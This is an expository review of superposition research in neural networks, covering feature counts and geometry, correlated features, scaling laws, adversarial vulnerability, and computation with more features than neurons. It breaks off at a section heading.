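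Such accidents need not be rare. If 100 features were assigned at random to 1,000 neurons, about five pairs would be expected to share a neuron. According to the review *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), Lecomte and colleagues showed mathematically that a constant fraction of these collisions ends in polysemantic neurons, even when neurons outnumber features. A real network could contain both accidental polysemantic neurons and ones that result from superposition. Superposition lets a network store more, so removing it should reduce performance somewhat. An accidental overlap has no such benefit, and a different starting point might avoid it.

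A neuron can be polysemantic even when no feature directions overlap. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features stored at right angles, one on each neuron. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, although no information is lost and the features don't interfere. They therefore define superposition without mentioning neurons. The directions must overlap, and a single decoder must still be able to recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Researchers can check this in a toy model by looking at W, but in a language model they first have to find the directions.

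## Are features in language models arranged as the toy model predicts?

The toy model of superposition predicts that a real network represents more features than it has dimensions, and that these features spread out into regular shapes, such as opposite pairs and pentagons, which keep interference low. The first prediction could hold without the second. In language models, the first is plausible but unproved, while the second has mostly failed. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to the toy model's simplifying assumption that features occur independently of each other.

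### Counting features

The evidence for the first prediction comes mostly from sparse autoencoders. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained one on the activations of a one-layer language model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, and extracted millions of directions that people could interpret. Many such directions have a clearer meaning than single neurons do, and some change a model's behaviour when researchers strengthen or weaken them.

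*Representational Capacity* (2026) takes the Claude result as direct evidence of superposition. It argues that the autoencoder lists far more features than the model's activations have dimensions, so the features must lie along nearly perpendicular directions. Part of this follows from geometry, since more than m directions in m dimensions can't all be perpendicular. But the length of the list doesn't show how many features the model has. As Shi and colleagues point out, researchers choose that length before they train the autoencoder, and the autoencoder may split one feature across several entries. The listed directions also don't have to be nearly perpendicular, because they could bunch together.

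A direction can also be easy to label without revealing much about what the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In many settings, the autoencoders for the random versions rebuilt activations about as accurately, and an automatic system could describe their directions about as well. A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still reflect the words it receives, which may be enough to produce readable directions. Shi and colleagues cite a similar result from Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who trained autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting points. These scored close to fully trained autoencoders on several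 common tests.

Proving superposition would require naming more features than a layer has dimensions and showing that a single decoder can read each of them to a stated accuracy. A 2023 study of the Pythia models by Wes Gurnee and others, described by Shi and colleagues, found suggestive evidence. In early layers, individual neurons responded to a particular compound word and also to unrelated phrases. For one compound, adding up the activations of three such neurons separated it almost perfectly from other phrases that shared one of its words. Superposition should produce this pattern in neurons, but the study didn't try to show that features outnumber neurons.

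A layer can have room for many more features than it has dimensions. Garg and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that if at most k out of d features are active at once, a layer needs a width of only about k² log d for one linear decoder to read them all to within a fixed error. For a given k, each doubling of the number of features requires the same small number of extra dimensions. The proof shows what a well-designed layer could hold, but not whether training produces such a layer. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still described superposition in large language models as "a hypothesis, not an established fact".

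Language models seem likely to have more features than dimensions. They recall facts about a vast number of people, places and books, using activations with only a few thousand dimensions. However, a model could describe each person by combining features from a smaller set, so the number of things it can describe is a poor guide to how many features it has.

### Clusters, circles and curves

Bricken and colleagues found that related features in language models cluster together instead of forming the toy model's pentagons, and Templeton and colleagues saw the same clustering in Claude 3 Sonnet. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar tendency for a fairly small set of meanings that people had rated, and argues that models use the overlap between related features to share information between them. In the original toy model this would be wasteful,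 because every positive overlap causes an error.

Some groups of features also have an order. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one direction. They grouped a sparse autoencoder's directions by similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In GPT-2 small, the days of the week lay around a circle in calendar order, and so did the months and the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, also had circles for days and months.

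When features are independent and equally common, the toy model gives no reason to prefer one order of points around a circle to another, even though the circle may look like one of its polygons. Seven points can be arranged in 360 different orders, counting mirror images as the same, and twelve points, one for each month, in almost 20 million.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles. They asked questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar questions about months, they answered 125 and 143 of 144 correctly. Next, the researchers moved an activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole layer's activations from a question about the other day.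 So the circle carried most of the information about the day that these models used. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got only 8 of the weekday questions and 10 of the month questions right, which suggests that a circle can form without being useful for this kind of arithmetic.

The most detailed case comes from a larger commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, October 2025; archival version 2026) describes how the model places line breaks in text of a fixed width. Its input is a sequence of numbers that stand for fragments of text, not an image of the page, so it has to compute how many characters the current line already holds and whether the next word will fit.

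The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. The curve is a one-dimensional manifold, meaning that a single number is enough to specify a position on it. When the researchers erased the part of the activations that contains the curve, the model's predictions got much worse only where a line break came next. When they moved an activation to a different place on the curve, the model broke the line as if the count had changed.

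A curve is a reasonable compromise between a straight line and a separate perpendicular direction for each count. On a straight line, neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart unless the line was very long, and separate directions would take up 150 dimensions. The model can also rotate a curve, using an attention head, a part that brings in information from earlier in the text. This head turns the curve for the current count until each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, so the match is strongest when the line of text is nearly full.

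Gurnee and colleagues reproduced the curve's ripples with a toy model of their own. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and made each point attract its six nearest neighbours on either side and repel all the others. The original toy model also resembles a set of points that repel each other, but the attraction between neighbours is new. The shortage of space carries over from the original. Six dimensions can't keep all the counts separate, so counts that are far apart still overlap somewhat, and Gurnee and colleagues identify the resulting ripples with interference.

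The same example shows how counting directions can mislead. Gurnee and colleagues' learned dictionary (a relative of the sparse autoencoder) has ten directions for the character count, each active over its own range of counts. Counting them doesn't show whether they are ten features in superposition in about six dimensions or ten markers along one curve.

### How correlated features help each other

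If features are independent, there is no reason for one to be near any other in particular. But features of real text can be correlated. For example, a text that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas.

To see what difference this makes, Prieto and colleagues kept the original network and replaced the invented data with real text. They took WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, discarded very common words such as prepositions, and kept the 10,000 most frequent of the rest. For every block of 20 lines or paragraphs, they made a bag of words, which is a list of 10,000 ones and zeros that marks which words appear in the block and ignores their order. This produced about 1.6 million training samples. Each word is a feature, so the experimenters still know the true features, but the features now occur together as they do in real writing. The network has to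 compress the 10,000 numbers into m hidden dimensions and then recover them.

The network still estimates feature i by adding its signal, ‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ, to the interference from other active features and a bias, then applying the ReLU. When features are independent, the interference carries no information about whether feature i is present, so the network can only keep it small or cut it off with the ReLU. But interference from correlated features can help the network estimate feature i. If the directions for December and Christmas overlap, December raises the estimate for Christmas, and tends to do so in texts where Christmas appears. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

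In the simplest example, two words always appear together and are stored in one dimension with a weight of 1/√2 each. Half of each word's value is recovered from its own signal and the other half from its partner's interference, so the model reconstructs both words exactly, even without a ReLU. The same weights gave McGrath's "confused" solution when the features were independent, but here the model never has to tell the two words apart.

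The general case works in the same way. Suppose the network has no ReLU, and leave out the bias by measuring every feature from its average. The estimate is then just signal plus interference. If εᵢ is the error that remains, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, then

interference = (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)xᵢ − εᵢ

The best such network performs principal component analysis and keeps the top m directions. If the features vary in at most m independent ways, εᵢ is zero and the interference supplies exactly the part of the feature that the signal lacks. Real text varies in far more than m ways, but a modest number of patterns account for much of the variation, so the interference is mostly helpful but includes some error. A ReLU and a negative bias can remove part of that error, particularly false positives.

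Elhage and colleagues also tried correlated features and saw some of them merge. According to Prieto and colleagues, those experiments missed the effect because the features came in separate pairs. Every pattern of variation then mattered about equally, and dropping any of them made some pair indistinguishable. Correlations between words overlap more, and a few broad patterns span thousands of words.

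Constructive interference also needs smaller weights. Networks often train with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. To recover a feature from its own signal, a network needs a column with a squared length of about 1, so the squared weights for d features add up to about d. If the network instead keeps the m main patterns, they add up to exactly m. In the two-word example, the total is 1 if the words share a direction and 2 if they have opposite directions. For all 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the total would be 200 if the network kept the main patterns and about 10,000 if it recovered each word from its own signal. Weight decay therefore pushes a network towards the solution that uses correlations, most strongly when m is much smaller than d.

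### Twelve features in a circle

Prieto and colleagues first tried this on a small synthetic problem with twelve features, one for each month. To make a sample, they picked a point on the calendar and switched each month on at random, with a high probability for months near that point and a low one for months on the other side of the year. Neighbouring months therefore often occur together, and opposite months almost never do.

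With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle, as a network without a ReLU does. If the data lay exactly in a plane and the network had two hidden dimensions, each column would have a squared length of 2/12, so each month would supply one sixth of its own reconstruction and the other months would supply the rest.

From six to ten dimensions, the features formed opposite pairs instead of a circle, as in the original toy model. The change probably came at six because six dimensions can hold six opposite pairs, enough for all twelve features. Opposite pairs only work with a ReLU, so the network without one kept the circular structure. With twelve dimensions, each feature had its own dimension and the overlaps disappeared.

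The same data can produce either geometry, depending on how tight the bottleneck is. The original toy model's shapes appear here when the bottleneck leaves a moderate amount of room.

### What happened with real text

The networks trained on Wikipedia behaved in much the same way. With 200 hidden dimensions, words formed clear clusters such as verbs, names and sports. With 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker but came back when the researchers added weight decay, as the argument about squared weights predicts. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the twelve months lay in a circle, which matches how they co-occur in the text. "Christmas" and "summer" sat near the months they belong to.

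Interference from other words helped the network recover the word "Beatles". The network almost entirely failed to recover it when it was the only word in the input, but in real samples it recovered more than half of the variation in whether the word appears. The other words improved the estimate in 81% of the samples that contain "Beatles". When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and the negative bias mostly suppressed the false alarm. One feature can therefore rely on both helpful interference and the suppression of false alarms.

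Because the experimenters know every feature, they can also count how many the network represents, which nobody has managed in a language model. In a network with 800 dimensions, about 4,600 words met a fairly lenient threshold of having half their variation recovered. A linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent of these, and the other 4,073 needed a nonlinear one. The toy model's first prediction therefore still holds with realistic correlations, at least in this small network.

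Different groups of words also lose their shared arrangement at different network widths. With more dimensions, the months became perpendicular to each other, while the Roman numerals, which are rarer, still lay in an ordered pattern. Words that the network recovered badly still landed in sensible clusters. So on a map of a language model's features, a direction can sit among the right neighbours even if the model stores very little about that feature.

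Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, reached a similar explanation using a different method. They studied word embeddings, simple models that give each word a list of numbers based only on which words appear near each other. If the chance that two months appear together depends only on how far apart they are in the year, the main patterns in the statistics are waves around the calendar. The slowest wave, which repeats once a year, puts the months on a circle, and faster, weaker waves add ripples. For historical years, which don't wrap around, the same reasoning gives an open curve. These predictions matched embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a large language model.

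They also tested the explanation by deleting from the statistics every case in which two months occur together, and the months still formed a circle. Many other words depend on the season. For example, "ski" appears with "December" more often than with "August", so the remaining statistics still had enough information to order the months. Correlation still explains the circle, but the correlations involve a large part of the vocabulary, not just the names of the twelve months.

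### Circles that have nothing to do with correlation

Some circles appear even when the data contain no correlations. Small networks that learn modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, arrange numbers in circles even though every pair of numbers occurs equally often. Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of feature to account for these circles.

A presence-coding feature records whether something is there, such as the word "cat". A linear classifier can detect it, and its position relative to other features doesn't matter in itself. If presence-coding features form a circle, it is because they are correlated and there are too few dimensions to give each its own. A value-coding feature records a number that a linear decoder can read off, such as a latitude or the sine of an angle. Two value-coding features form a map or a circle because of what they measure, which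 can happen without superposition.

To demonstrate value coding, the researchers trained a small network to predict the compass direction from one American city to another, using the 1,000 largest cities. No pair appeared more than once, so there were no correlations between cities to exploit. A linear decoder fitted to some of the cities predicted the others' map coordinates with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be perfect). When the researchers kept only the directions in the network's representation that encoded the coordinates, its accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. When they removed only those directions, it fell to 22%. In the same two tests on addition modulo 113, accuracy fell from 100% to 94% and 3%, respectively.

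We therefore can't tell from a circle in a plot why the features are arranged that way. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement matches the way the features occur together. By this test, the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku looks like value coding, since two counts never occur at the same position in a line.

The weekdays seem to be closer to presence coding. Engels and colleagues had found hints of a continuous scale in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, examined this in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL, with the main results from Llama. They found the same shifts, but clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved a day about as far as clock times did. Pushing an activation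 halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by about a minute at most, whereas an equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. In more than 30,000 web excerpts, the days formed seven separate clusters once the researchers had subtracted the shift that each context gives to all seven days.

These results suggest that the model has seven states in calendar order, with nothing meaningful stored between them. Correlated word features would produce this pattern. Gupta and colleagues caution that weekdays are a discrete set, so a continuous quantity such as colour might give different results.

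This also affects how one counts features. Engels and colleagues treat the months as one two-dimensional feature, with no superposition among them. Prieto and colleagues show that twelve one-dimensional features with a good deal of superposition can produce the same circle, so one cannot tell from a plot alone which description is right.

The study by Prieto and colleagues has limits. A bag of words ignores word order and leaves out the many features of a language model that aren't words. The network has to decode with the same weights it uses to encode, and there is no complete theory yet of when constructive interference outweighs filtering. The results also depend on the choice of 20 records per sample, because longer samples strengthen the shared patterns and make the effect larger. The researchers repeated the main results on a second collection of web text and in a small transformer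 (the type of network behind most language models), but they had trained that transformer to list the words it had already seen rather than predict the next one. The link to large language models is therefore based on the similarity of the shapes found in both. A more direct test would be to train language models with different widths and amounts of weight decay, and see whether their clusters and circles change as they did in the toy networks.

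## Does superposition explain scaling laws and adversarial examples?

Larger language models predict text better, and the improvement is regular enough that developers plan training runs around it. The regularity is called a scaling law. It usually takes the form

L = C/m^a + L₀

where m is the model's width (the number of dimensions in its activations), a is the exponent, and L₀ is the loss that remains at any width, partly because no model can predict text perfectly. If a is 1, doubling the width halves the part of the loss that depends on width. If a is 0.2, the same gain takes 32 times the width.

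Researchers don't agree on why loss follows such a curve. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) attribute it to interference between features in superposition. They kept the network from the toy model of superposition but changed the data so that all features are equally important and some are more common than others. Feature i is active with probability pᵢ, and the features are numbered from most common to rarest. An active feature's value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, and on average one feature is active at a time. In the largest experiments, the networks had between 8 and 1,024 dimensions for 10,240 features.

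Normally the data and the training process determine how much superposition a network ends up with. To control it separately, Liu and colleagues adjusted weight decay. Ordinary weight decay of strength γ shrinks each feature's column of weights slightly at every training step:

Wᵢ ← Wᵢ − ηγWᵢ

where η is the step size. A rare feature produces few errors to counteract the shrinking, so its column tends to vanish. For negative γ, the researchers used another rule,

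Wᵢ ← Wᵢ + η|γ|Wᵢ(1/‖Wᵢ‖ − 1)

which lengthens columns shorter than 1 and shortens longer ones, so that even rare features keep a direction. The lengths cluster near 0 and 1, and a feature counts as represented if its column is longer than 1/2. At γ = 0.1, the large networks represented roughly m features, about as many as could have perpendicular directions. This is weak superposition. At γ = −1 they represented all of them, which is strong superposition.

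### Loss from missing features

Suppose a network stores the m commonest features perfectly and ignores the rest. Its error on an ignored feature equals the feature's value, which has an average square of 4/3 when the feature is active. The loss is then

L = (4/3) Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₘ₎ pᵢ

or 4/3 times the summed frequency of everything left out. If pᵢ is proportional to 1/i^α, with α greater than 1 and many more features than dimensions, the sum is close to the area under the curve beyond m:

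∫ₘ^∞ i^(−α) di = m^(1−α)/(α − 1)

So the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1). The trained networks with weak superposition agreed well with this calculation. Their loss followed a power law only when the feature frequencies did, and not when the frequencies fell exponentially or linearly.

### Loss from crowding

In strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference between features. When only feature j is active, the squared error on feature i is proportional to the squared overlap, (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)².

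If we treat the columns as having length 1 and rotate the axes so that one axis lies along Wⱼ, the overlap between Wᵢ and Wⱼ is the component of Wᵢ along that axis. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of the m components of Wᵢ add up to 1, so if the directions are well spread, the squared overlap averages 1/m.

A clever arrangement of the directions barely helps. For n vectors of length 1, the average squared overlap can't be less than

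(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

which is close to 1/m when n is much larger than m. With 1,000 features, the limit is 0.0190 in 50 dimensions and 0.0090 in 100. The frequencies of the features don't appear in this formula, so the loss should fall as 1/m for many kinds of data. In the large networks, the measured exponent was 1.01 for exponentially falling frequencies, 1.0 for a power law and 0.89 for a straight line. The ReLU and the biases remove some of the interference, but Liu and colleagues argue that the rest shrinks at the same rate.

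Very uneven frequencies change the result. At most m(m + 1)/2 directions in m dimensions can all have equally small overlaps. In the trained networks, about m²/2 of the features had small overlaps, and the others crowded together. If the crowded features cause most of the loss, the tail begins at m²/2 instead of m, and the same integral gives an exponent of 2(α − 1). The measured exponents roughly followed the rule

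a ≈ max{1, 2(α − 1)}

| α | Exponent, weak | Exponent, strong | Loss left after doubling the width, weak | Loss left after doubling the width, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 87% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 71% | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 25% |

At the same width, networks with strong superposition also had lower loss. Liu and colleagues suggest that training methods encouraging superposition could let smaller language models match larger ones.

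The rule summarises the experiments, and nobody has derived it. It is also slightly odd, because a sum of two shrinking terms normally ends up following the slower one, so the rule should take the smaller of the two exponents, but it takes the larger. Training must therefore rearrange the directions as the network widens, and Liu and colleagues say they can't predict exactly where the switch happens. When they trained networks wide enough for all the features to have small overlaps, the exponent stayed near 1 for α below 1.5, but above that it rose more slowly than 2(α − 1).

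*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) found that the 1/m law also requires a minimum width. Its toy network had 10,000 equally common features, with about 50 active at a time. Narrow networks stored some features and dropped others, although nothing distinguished the two groups. Dropping a feature adds the same loss at any width, while the loss from interference when storing it shrinks as the network widens and grows with the number of active features, E. The two losses are equal at a width proportional to E log(n/E), where n is the total number of features. The loss falls slowly below that width and as 1/m well above it. Uneven frequencies raise the threshold, because rare features are the last to be assigned a direction.

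### From the toy network to language models

To compare the toy model with real language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token (a word or fragment of a word) as a feature. A language model's last part, the head, is a grid of weights with one row per token. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its row with the final activations. More than fifty thousand tokens have to share at most a few thousand dimensions.

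The researchers examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. Every token had a row of nonzero length, which they took as evidence of strong superposition. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, though the data were too noisy to fit a line. Token frequencies followed a power law with α close to 1, for which the toy model predicts a loss exponent of 1. The researchers measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted a single exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 to all the results.

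They also inferred an exponent for Chinchilla, a family of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling. Its loss falls with the number of parameters to the power 0.35 ± 0.02, and the number of parameters grows with width to the power 2.52 ± 0.03. Multiplying these exponents shows that loss falls with width to the power 0.88 ± 0.06.

Both values are close to 1, but superposition may not be the reason. The fit to the open models has 18 adjustable numbers, 16 of which are constants, one for each pairing of a model family with a collection of text. The evidence about the exponent therefore comes only from how loss changes with width within each family. Within a family, loss was nearly linear in 1/m, with similar slopes across families, so the fit isn't just a product of its flexibility.

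The overlaps in the head are weaker evidence, because a head filled with random numbers would also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. Shi and colleagues add that the measurements leave out the layers before the head, where a model may represent many things that aren't tokens, such as the number of characters in a line. If the frequencies of those features fall off much more steeply than those of tokens, the toy model predicts a different exponent.

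Wider models also tend to be deeper. Parameter count is roughly proportional to the number of layers times the square of the width, so an exponent of 2.52 means that doubling Chinchilla's width comes with about 1.4 times as many layers. Some of the improvement attributed to width in the fit could come from the added layers.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, tried to separate the two effects by fitting

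L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

where ℓ is the number of layers and τ measures training time. They attribute the width term to superposition and the depth term to layers that do similar work and average out one another's errors. The formula fitted both Pythia and Chinchilla well. For Pythia, however, they had to estimate the last three constants from only six models, and they call this part of the evidence less conclusive. Their main fits also held the exponents at the predicted values, which shows that 1/m is compatible with the data but doesn't rule out other values.

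In the Farseer model family, the number of layers is exactly proportional to the width, so both terms shrink as 1/m and no fit can separate them. We would therefore expect an exponent near 1 from superposition, from averaging across layers, or from both.

### Rival accounts and later tests

A well-known alternative is the quantization model, which Eric Michaud, Ziming Liu and others proposed in 2023. A network learns separate skills, starting with the ones it needs most often, and its loss comes from the skills it hasn't learned yet. The mathematics is the same as for weak superposition, with skills in place of features. The loss follows a power law because the frequencies of the skills do, and the exponent depends on the data. If the skills were tokens, with α near 1, models would improve much more slowly with size than they do. But the skills could be something else, and nobody has listed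 them and measured their frequencies. This makes the quantization model hard to refute, whereas the superposition account predicts a specific exponent.

The two kinds of explanation may apply at different stages of training. Liu and Gore cite a theory that derives how loss falls with the amount of training data from the statistics of language. The theory predicts an exponent between 0.14 and 0.19, which matches early training, but the exponent is closer to 1/3 later.

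So far, superposition has matched language models better on width than on training time. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, studied a teacher-student model in which superposition makes the loss fall roughly as 1 over training time, whatever the statistics of the data. Learning is up to ten times faster than without superposition. In language models, the loss falls with an exponent of about 1/3 rather than 1, which Liu and Gore attribute to softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities.

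All three of these 2026 papers share authors with the original one. Guo and colleagues also cite an outside experiment from April 2026, in which Sarkar and Deka trained narrow networks to imitate a large language model. Below a critical width that scaled as E log(n/E), the loss stopped falling at a floor, which they attributed to dropped features. This result is better evidence for the minimum width than for the 1/m law.

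A stronger test, along the lines Shi and colleagues suggest, would change a language model's width or feature statistics and check whether interference predicts the change in loss. The result still might not apply to the largest models. Liu and colleagues expected models above about 70 billion parameters to grow mainly by adding layers, so that depth would become the limit.

### How an attacker uses interference

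Interference is usually small in the toy model because few features are active at once. But an attacker can activate many features together by designing an adversarial example, such as a photograph that looks unchanged to a person but gets the wrong label.

Elhage and colleagues found that, as superposition formed, the toy network became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Its vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

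The squared overlaps suggest why. If an attacker changes each input xⱼ by a small amount δⱼ, the total effect on output i, before the ReLU, is Σⱼ δⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ). For a change of fixed total length δ, the attacker does best by making each δⱼ proportional to the overlap. The output then moves by

δ√(Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²) ≈ δ√(n/m)

because the sum contains n squared overlaps that average about 1/m each. Without superposition, the same change would move the output by at most δ. With five features per dimension, the attacker can move it about 2.2 times as far, and the squared error is five times as large. No single input has to change much.

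*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) works out the best attack for a small classifier. Each synthetic input lists evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network compresses the input x into m dimensions, h = Wₑx, and gives class c the score w_c·h. The experimenters can recompute the correct answer after any change to the input, so they count an attack as successful only if it changes the network's answer but not the correct one.

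To make class b beat class a, an attacker has to raise (w_b − w_a)·Wₑx. The best change of a given length is therefore in the direction

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_b − w_a)

This changes the evidence for an unrelated class c in proportion to the overlap between w_c and w_b − w_a. The researchers compared the formula with attacks from a standard search method, which repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that most increases the loss. The cosine similarity was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions scored about 0. This agreement is not very surprising, since in a linear network such a search should end up close to the formula's direction.

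In a more informative test, the researchers widened the network. Once it had as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes in perpendicular directions, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. An attacker could change the network's answer only by adding enough evidence for another class to make that class the correct answer. When the researchers kept the width fixed and added classes, accuracy under attack fell.

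The same geometry may explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another. Two networks with the same arrangement of features have the same best attacks, even if their hidden spaces are rotated relative to each other, because rotation doesn't change how much the features overlap. Correlations in the data make separately trained networks more likely to learn the same arrangement. With independent inputs, 5% of attacks transferred between networks. This rose to 33% when the classes were correlated in pairs, and to 98% when correlations linked all the classes in a circle.

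### Attacks on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, and put a narrow layer just before the final scores. In one attack that changed the model's classification from "truck" to "car", the altered image also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as the overlaps predicted. On CIFAR-10, a collection of images in ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

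However, attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions for ten classes, the point at which the synthetic network had become immune. Shi and colleagues report that accuracy under attack stayed low and roughly constant as the layer's width changed. Overlap between classes in the final layer therefore helps shape the attacks on these classifiers, but attacks can succeed without it. Features that overlap in earlier layers could still be responsible, but Stevinson and colleagues mostly leave that question to later work. They say superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but don't claim it is necessary.

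They also trained classifiers without the narrow layer. As they increased the weight decay, the number of dimensions that held most of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. In the scaling experiments, by contrast, weight decay had reduced superposition. The results probably differ because the toy network could drop its rare features, while a classifier has to keep all ten classes and so packs them more tightly.

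Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Their title is a response to a 2019 paper in which Andrew Ilyas and others attribute adversarial examples to patterns in the data that predict the label but are easily disturbed.

They trained toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions and confirmed that vulnerability generally rises with superposition, apart from an unexplained dip where the features form opposite pairs. They also tested whether making networks more robust reduces superposition, using adversarial training, which mixes attacked examples into the training data. The networks became more robust and represented fewer features per dimension. In the two networks they compared in detail, the average interference between features was about half as large in the robust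 one. Some networks were more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features probably matters too.

### Two ways to count features

The features in a real network are unknown, so Gorton and Lewis had to estimate superposition indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of several versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different strengths. When the autoencoders could use only a fixed number of directions at once (8, 16 or 32), they reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately. Gorton and Lewis took the smaller error as a sign of less superposition, reasoning that fewer features are easier for an autoencoder to capture.

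Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used a different measure and got a different answer. They also trained sparse autoencoders, but then calculated each direction's share, pᵢ, of the total activation over many inputs. The effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

If four directions have equal shares, F is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition. In toy models, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the known amount of superposition.

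By this measure, adversarial training sometimes increased the number of features while making a network more robust. This happened on simple tasks when the network had capacity to spare. On harder tasks, or in networks with less capacity, the number of features fell. The experiments covered several kinds of network, including ResNet-18, and three datasets of small images.

The two measures can disagree because reconstruction error depends heavily on how many features are active in each image, while F depends on how evenly the whole collection of images uses the autoencoder's directions. For example, one network might have 100 equally common features, with five active in each image, and another might have 20, with ten active. An autoencoder that can use eight directions at once could reconstruct the first network's activations exactly, but not the second's. The first network would therefore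 seem to have less superposition by reconstruction error, but more by F, which gives it 100 features against the second's 20. Adversarial training might give a network more features in total but fewer active ones per image, in which case both measurements would be correct.

The tasks also differ. The classifiers that Gorton and Lewis examined sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, which is hard for a network as small as ResNet18. On a task like that, Bereska and colleagues would also expect adversarial training to reduce the number of features.

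Both measures also depend on how well the autoencoder recovers the features. If it splits one feature across several directions, F goes up. If adversarial training confines the activations to fewer dimensions, they become easier to reconstruct, whatever features they contain. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot directly change superposition in a real network to see whether the network's robustness changes.

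All of these attacks were on toy networks or image classifiers. An attacker can change every pixel of an image by a tiny amount but has to replace whole tokens in a text, so the toy model's small changes have no exact counterpart in a language model's text input.

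## Do networks compute with more features than neurons?

The toy model of superposition only has to store and reconstruct its inputs. A language model also has to compute new features from the stored ones, for example by combining "New" and "York" into the name of a city. Neurons supply the nonlinear functions this requires. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) defines a layer as computing in superposition if it has fewer neurons than the output features it computes.

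Researchers have designed small networks that compute with more features than neurons, and have trained others to do so. But one well-known example turned out to be an artifact, and the evidence from language models is still indirect.

### Absolute values

The network that Elhage and colleagues trained to compute absolute values was an early test. Its inputs lie between −1 and 1, and two neurons are enough to handle one of them exactly, because

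|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

With three features and six neurons, the trained network used this solution. Another network had 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features at two neurons each. When the features were dense, each neuron represented a single feature. When the features were sparse enough, they shared neurons, and the network approximated more absolute values than it had neurons. Many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and one or more minor features with small weights. Neurons in language models often look similar, with a clear meaning when they are strongly active and a mix of meanings when they are weakly active.

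The researchers also traced how two features can share a neuron. Suppose the neuron computes h = ReLU(2a − b/2), then adds h/2 to the output for a and 2h to the output for b. If only b is active, at −1, h is 1/2. The output for b correctly receives 1, and the output for a wrongly receives only 1/4. If only a is active, at 1, h is 2. The output for a correctly receives 1, but the output for b wrongly receives 4. A second neuron corrects this large error by lowering the output for b whenever a is positive, and the ReLU on the output turns a negative result into zero.

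Elhage and colleagues couldn't say how much extra computation the network gained by sharing neurons among features. They produced the sharing by making the data sparser, which changes the task, so the losses before and after are not comparable.

### Many ANDs from few neurons

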